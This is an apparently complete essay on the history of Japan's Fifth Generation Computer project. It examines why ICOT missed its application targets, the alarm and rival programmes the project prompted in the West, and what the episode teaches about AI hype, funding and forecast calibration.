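ICOT chose and wrote the applications itself. Shapiro called this an artificial setting and proposed paying outside groups to write applications they cared about, with perhaps 50 grants of about ¥10 million a year each. He thought this would return far more than an applications team inside ICOT. David Kahaner, who wrote the US Navy's account of the final conference, suggested that ICOT should have let a few big applications drive the project, so that its researchers would solve the problems that needed solving instead of those that interested them. When he and his colleagues asked industrial officials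 how the project had affected their companies, they consistently got a polite "not much". Clark added that ICOT hadn't documented its methods well enough for outsiders to repeat its experiments.

Two of MITI's earlier projects support this explanation. In one, 17 firms spent ¥7.5 billion from 1976 to 1981 on tools for writing software. They chose the language PL/I because it seemed neutral between the firms' scientific and business programmers, but few people used it, and the tools never spread widely. Companies had a similar complaint about ICOT's language. The other project, on recognising characters and images, ran from 1971 to 1980 and cost about ¥22 billion. This time, the firms developed the parts themselves and built on work they already had under way. Toshiba and Fujitsu turned some of the results into products, including machines that read addresses for the post office. Unlike the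 parallel inference machine, which no particular customer had asked for, the address readers met a need at the post office.

Better organisation would probably have put more of ICOT's software to use, but poor organisation doesn't fully explain why the project missed its 1981 target for translation. The Japanese companies developing their own translation systems had good commercial reasons to succeed, and they didn't reach that target either.

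### The same software on faster machines

One way to separate these explanations is to ask whether ICOT's software would have met the 1981 application targets on much faster commodity machines. Something close to this test has happened, because ordinary processors kept improving after ICOT moved KL1 to Unix workstations. The largest PIM ran at about 150 million LIPS, 500 times the speed of a workstation running at 300,000 LIPS. Closing that gap takes about nine doublings, so at 18 months each, a single ordinary processor would have caught up with the whole machine by about 2004.

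Nobody used that speed to make KL1 programs translate newspapers or play Go at first dan, though few people tried, since KL1 had a small following. Prolog kept its built-in search and had a substantial community and several fast compilers, but its users didn't meet those targets with hand-written rules either.

Speech recognition offers the clearest comparison, and there the method mattered much more than the computer's speed. In 1990 the American company Dragon Systems began selling a dictation program with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, though the user had to pause after each one. It ran on a personal computer with an added circuit board. That computer was hundreds of times slower than the largest PIM, but the program used statistics from recordings of speech where ICOT would have used rules.

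In 1990, Go, translation and open conversation would have required more than a better method. The programs that eventually succeeded needed far more computing power than PIM had, and those for translation and conversation also needed enormous collections of text. So hardware did hold these goals back, but even if ICOT had kept PIM ten times faster than RISC workstations, its programs would still have lacked the necessary knowledge.

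The one target ICOT might have met was question answering in a professional field. With XCON, a company maintained about 10,000 rules in one narrow subject on ordinary computers. Warren thought ICOT had perhaps put too much effort into hardware and operating systems, and too little into the knowledge-processing software at the centre of the original plan. If ICOT had used workstations, found a customer and put most of its staff on one such application, it could plausibly have combined that many rules with a vocabulary of 5,000 words by 1992.

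## What the episode teaches about hype, national races and forecasting

Outside Japan, the Fifth Generation project mattered more for the alarm it caused than for its machines. People have since cited it as evidence that AI attracts hype, that governments waste money racing one another, and that forecasts about AI deserve little trust.

### What Western readers heard

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, did the most to spread the alarm. In *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine version of their book, they argued that the wealth of nations would come to depend on knowledge more than on land, labour or capital. They thought Japan had been the first to act on this and planned to sell knowledge, which they called the "miracle product", as other countries sell energy or food. They warned that whoever had the best reasoning machines would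 hold an "unequivocal advantage" in business and in war, and that Japan might have it by the mid-1990s, so they urged the United States to adopt a plan of its own at once.

The committee's 1981 report had been more careful, leaving room for dead ends and revised targets. Feigenbaum and McCorduck turned its hope of some bargaining power into "leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad". They wrote that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. ICOT did have a partial success, since it reached its speed target, and no such lead followed. (Their broader prediction has aged better. Companies do now sell machine-made answers to anyone who wants them, though about thirty years later than expected and by a different method.)

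Feigenbaum and McCorduck also reported evidence against their own case. Some of ICOT's researchers came from firms that expected the project to be an international embarrassment. When the two visited ICOT in 1982, its whole staff of 40 shared one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals. They still judged the project's odds to be better than they seemed.

Reviewers passed the story on. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* told readers to expect machines capable of intelligent reasoning in ten years, "if all goes according to schedule". In New Zealand, Birss's *Computers that think in Japanese?* described the book as a call to arms.

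Fuchi later complained that the project's public image had been sensational, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a chapter of an online history. His complaint had some merit, but the planners had helped create that image by promising "developments and phenomena heretofore undreamed of" and setting targets for natural conversation and Go.

McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of AI, made a much better forecast at the time in *The Fifth Generation*, his review of the book. He thought ICOT would almost certainly succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, because that was straightforward engineering. He doubted the larger goal, because it needed scientific discoveries about common sense that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". McCarthy had a stake in the argument, since common sense was his own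 field, but both predictions were right.

### Does hype bring on a winter?

In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of American AI, Garvey (2018) argues that researchers have rarely kept their promises about AI, but that those promises have been essential to getting funding. If so, telling researchers to be more modest isn't enough, because the modest ones may not get funded.

Some researchers warned against the hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces the term "AI winter" to a 1984 panel of senior AI scientists. The moderator, Drew McDermott, worried that high expectations would "eventually result in disaster" and urged the field to discipline itself. The market for Lisp machines began to collapse about three years later.

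Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, asked whether AI was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." He did not blame winters only on hype. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, quotes him as saying that a critical British government report of 1973 "created a bow-wave effect that led to funding cuts across Europe". Officials can start a winter by cutting research funding, whether or not customers are disappointed.

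The winter Hendler feared didn't come. Within a few years neural networks had greatly improved speech and image recognition, and companies were investing heavily. This counts against the idea that AI must go through regular cycles of boom and bust, though it doesn't refute Hendler's warning, which depended on what people did next. The Fifth Generation project is also a poor example of such a cycle, because ICOT kept its funding through the winter of the late 1980s.

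### The programmes that followed

Several governments started large computing programmes within three years of the project's announcement:

| Programme | Years | Approximate cost | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project (Japan) | 1982–93 | ¥54 billion ($216–430 million) | Parallel reasoning machines, logic software |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Chips, parallel computers, military AI |
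| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1984–90 | £350 million | Chips, software engineering, expert systems, user interfaces |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU, about $1.2 billion | Chips, software, office and factory systems |

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners wanted a machine that could see, hear, speak and reason, and they chose military applications, including a self-steering vehicle, to drive the research. The program did not produce such a machine, and a new head of DARPA's computing office cut its AI research sharply after 1987.

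American companies also formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. From 1984 it housed Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. McCarthy had found this work missing at ICOT. After decades of work and millions of rules, Cyc still couldn't hold an open-ended conversation.

Britain could have joined Japan instead. It sent academics, officials and business people to the 1981 launch conference, but they concluded that Britain would do better to copy Japan's approach than to join its project. The Alvey programme revived British AI research after the cuts of the 1970s, as *AI winter* recounts, but it never got money for its second phase.

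Japan was not the only reason for these programmes. European governments already worried about American computer makers, and DARPA wanted faster computers for its own reasons. According to the 1992 newspaper story that Watkins reproduces, the Defense Department started its programme only "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge. The threat made the programmes easier to justify, but nobody can say how much smaller they would have been without it.

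### Did the rivals overreact?

The project's budget was too small to support talk of Japanese dominance. A 2026 retrospective in the magazine Tokyo Weekender reports that the project never cost more than 1% of the Japanese electronics industry's annual spending on research and development. The share was probably much lower. ICOT's budget peaked in 1991 at about ¥7.2 billion, a quarter of 1% of the roughly ¥3 trillion a year the industry was spending by then. IBM alone spent about $5 billion on research and development that year, nearly a hundred times as much as ICOT.

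Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million on the project and that industry would match or perhaps double that, for a total of at least $900 million. According to Creative Computing, the companies had given no money by the summer of 1984, although about 100 of their people were helping part-time. The whole project cost less than half of the expected $900 million, even at the 1992 exchange rate.

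A small budget doesn't rule out a large discovery, though. Western governments had a better reason for calm in McCarthy's question of whether anyone at ICOT was working on the hard part. He objected to the "apocalyptic language" of a battle that only one computer industry could survive. He also feared that the hope of quick applications was drawing students away from basic research.

The historian Colin Garvey has made the fullest case that the West misread the project. In the *Pacific Historical Review*, he argues that it was open, international and directed at public goods, and that it planned no commercial products, but that American computer experts presented it as an economic threat and policymakers believed them. Garvey is right about the openness but too generous about the aims. The committee expected the project's machines to become the core computers of the 1990s, so foreign computer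 makers had reason to see them as competition, though they misjudged how likely the project was to succeed.

The argument for treating Japan's project as a threat is that doing so brought funding to good research. Feigenbaum himself held this view. *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, an anonymous online history, quotes him as crediting the Fifth Generation with shaking Western "parsimony" towards computer science. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes a decade of unprecedented investment in computing on both sides of the Pacific. Uchida and Fuchi, in *Preface*, their introduction to ICOT's 1992 evaluation, list the project's effect on government research in many countries among the subjects evaluators raised.

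Some of that money did produce results. The Strategic Computing Initiative funded work on self-driving vehicles that later projects built on. It also funded DART, a program for planning military transport. DARPA said that DART alone had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. DARPA was judging its own investment, but the army did use the program in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA also supported Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which in 1988 recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sphinx relied on statistics from recordings, the method that later met the Japanese dictation target.

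These two views are compatible, since Western governments were wrong about the danger but some of the work they funded was worthwhile. The useful results don't justify exaggerating a threat, because the same money might have funded better research if nobody had been in a hurry. McCarthy wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for funds. He warned that under a single national plan, the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted.

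Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the Fifth Generation the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economic power, and looks to it for lessons about the rivalry with China. The comparison is a useful reminder to check what a rival is building. It is limited, however, because Western governments in 1983 were reacting mostly to a plan, whereas American and Chinese companies can now buy or download many of each other's models and test them.

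### Plans that need everything to work

A plan becomes fragile when it needs several advances together. The full 1981 design needed at least five: a fast parallel machine, a logic language that could use it, a way to collect enormous amounts of knowledge, programs that could understand speech and ordinary language, and a way to make all of these work as one system. Suppose each had a 70% chance of success by 1990. If the chances were independent, the chance of getting all five would be

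0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

If the five steps were independent, the planners would have needed about a 93% chance of success at each to have a 70% chance overall. But the steps were not independent, because a good team or a generous budget helps with all of them. This makes success at all five more likely, but it can't be more likely than success at the least likely step.

The same arithmetic works in the opposite direction when there are several ways to reach a goal. If five independent approaches each have only a 30% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is about 17%, so the chance that at least one works is about 83%. This is a good argument for McCarthy's preference for funding many competing proposals. It also means that someone who doubts every existing approach can still be wrong to bet against a solution.

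The newspaper story in Watkins argued that Japan's ability to "stay the course" had become a liability because the computer industry had changed direction. ICOT did quickly drop speech, pictures and Go, but it kept the special hardware and the logic language, on which everything else depended. Persistence isn't always a mistake, since the few researchers who kept working on neural networks through the 1990s turned out to be right.

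Forecasters also need to know whether a date is a target or an estimate. A month after ICOT opened, its hardware team showed Fuchi a schedule for building the first prototype in two years, which they already considered reckless. Feigenbaum and McCorduck report that he angrily told them to try for a year and a half. A manager may have good reasons to set such a deadline, but it isn't an estimate of when the work will be finished.

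### Targets that someone can score

The committee deserves credit for publishing numbers, but a number is of little use without a stated measure. Anyone could have scored the translation target if it had read, "By the end of 1990, the system will translate 200 newspaper sentences that its designers have not seen, and two professional translators will accept at least 180 of them without changes." McCarthy complained in 1983 that the level of intelligence and the applications were both "ill-defined".

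Vague forecasts remain common. Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary of the results, notes that predictions by Bill Gates and Microsoft's other early leaders were too vague about timing to score. The blog Cold Takes looked for systematic evidence on futurists' track records and found little.

One failed forecast, however clear the failure, can't show how good a forecaster is. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, so one miss is consistent with good calibration. Even twenty forecasts help only a little. If each of twenty independent events really has a 70% chance, between 10 and 17 of them will happen about 95% of the time, so it would be hard to tell this forecaster from one whose true rate is 60%. The committee gave no probabilities, and its thirteen targets weren't thirteen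 independent tests, because many of them depended on the same untried method.

Looking only at famous failures is also misleading. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample. Some notorious quotations are unreliable too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

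Muehlhauser also concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow expert systems. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, none closely connected with the excitement over expert systems. Feigenbaum and McCorduck are a partial exception. They wrote of machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence", but gave no date for it. So the Fifth Generation project is weak evidence that experts always expect human-level AI too soon, because the Japanese committee was forecasting something more limited.

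### Was it ahead of its time?

Many recent accounts are more favourable to the project. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls it ahead of its time, though a commercial failure. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* suggests that it may have failed because it was "too far ahead of its time", and points to the parallel processors in modern data centres. Tokyo Weekender writes that ICOT's research partly inspired the advances behind search engines, smartphones and modern AI.

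The planners were right that parallel computing would become central. But today's AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. A GPU performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, whereas ICOT built PIM to run logic programs, which are much less regular. American companies were also building large parallel computers at the time. ICOT probably influenced some later work, but GPUs did not develop from its research.

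Logic has a stronger claim. AI systems now write mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a small, reliable program checks every step by rules of inference. Fuchi and his colleagues would have recognised the value of this. However, the system that finds the proof is usually a neural network trained on a great many examples, whereas ICOT had hoped to do that part with logic and fast search.

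The planners saw early what people would want from computers, but they expected the computers' knowledge to come from hand-written rules, and it came from data and experience instead. Faster machines alone didn't help, so it is misleading to call the project "ahead of its time", as if it only had to wait for better hardware.

### When a deadline passes

A forecaster who concluded in 1992 that the abilities on the committee's list were remote would have been just as wrong. Dictation software was already on sale, while conversation took about three more decades. People could learn a good deal about hand-written rules from the project's failure, but much less about how far away each goal was.

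A rough calculation shows how much a missed date should change someone's mind. Suppose that in 1982 a forecaster thought it equally likely that translation was an easy problem or a hard one. If it was easy, the project had a 60% chance of solving it by 1992; if it was hard, only 5%. The project then fails. The chance that the problem is easy falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30.

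The forecaster should lower the estimate from 50% to about 30%, which is still well above zero. And a problem that is hard for one method may be much easier for another.

Experts have since made large errors in the opposite direction, predicting advances too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, who expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, in 2051 and to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. AI systems had done both by 2026, 25 and 40 years early. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which was too soon.

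Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described part of the difficulty in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that people tend to extend past trends, so they predict faster trains and overlook the possibility of aeroplanes.
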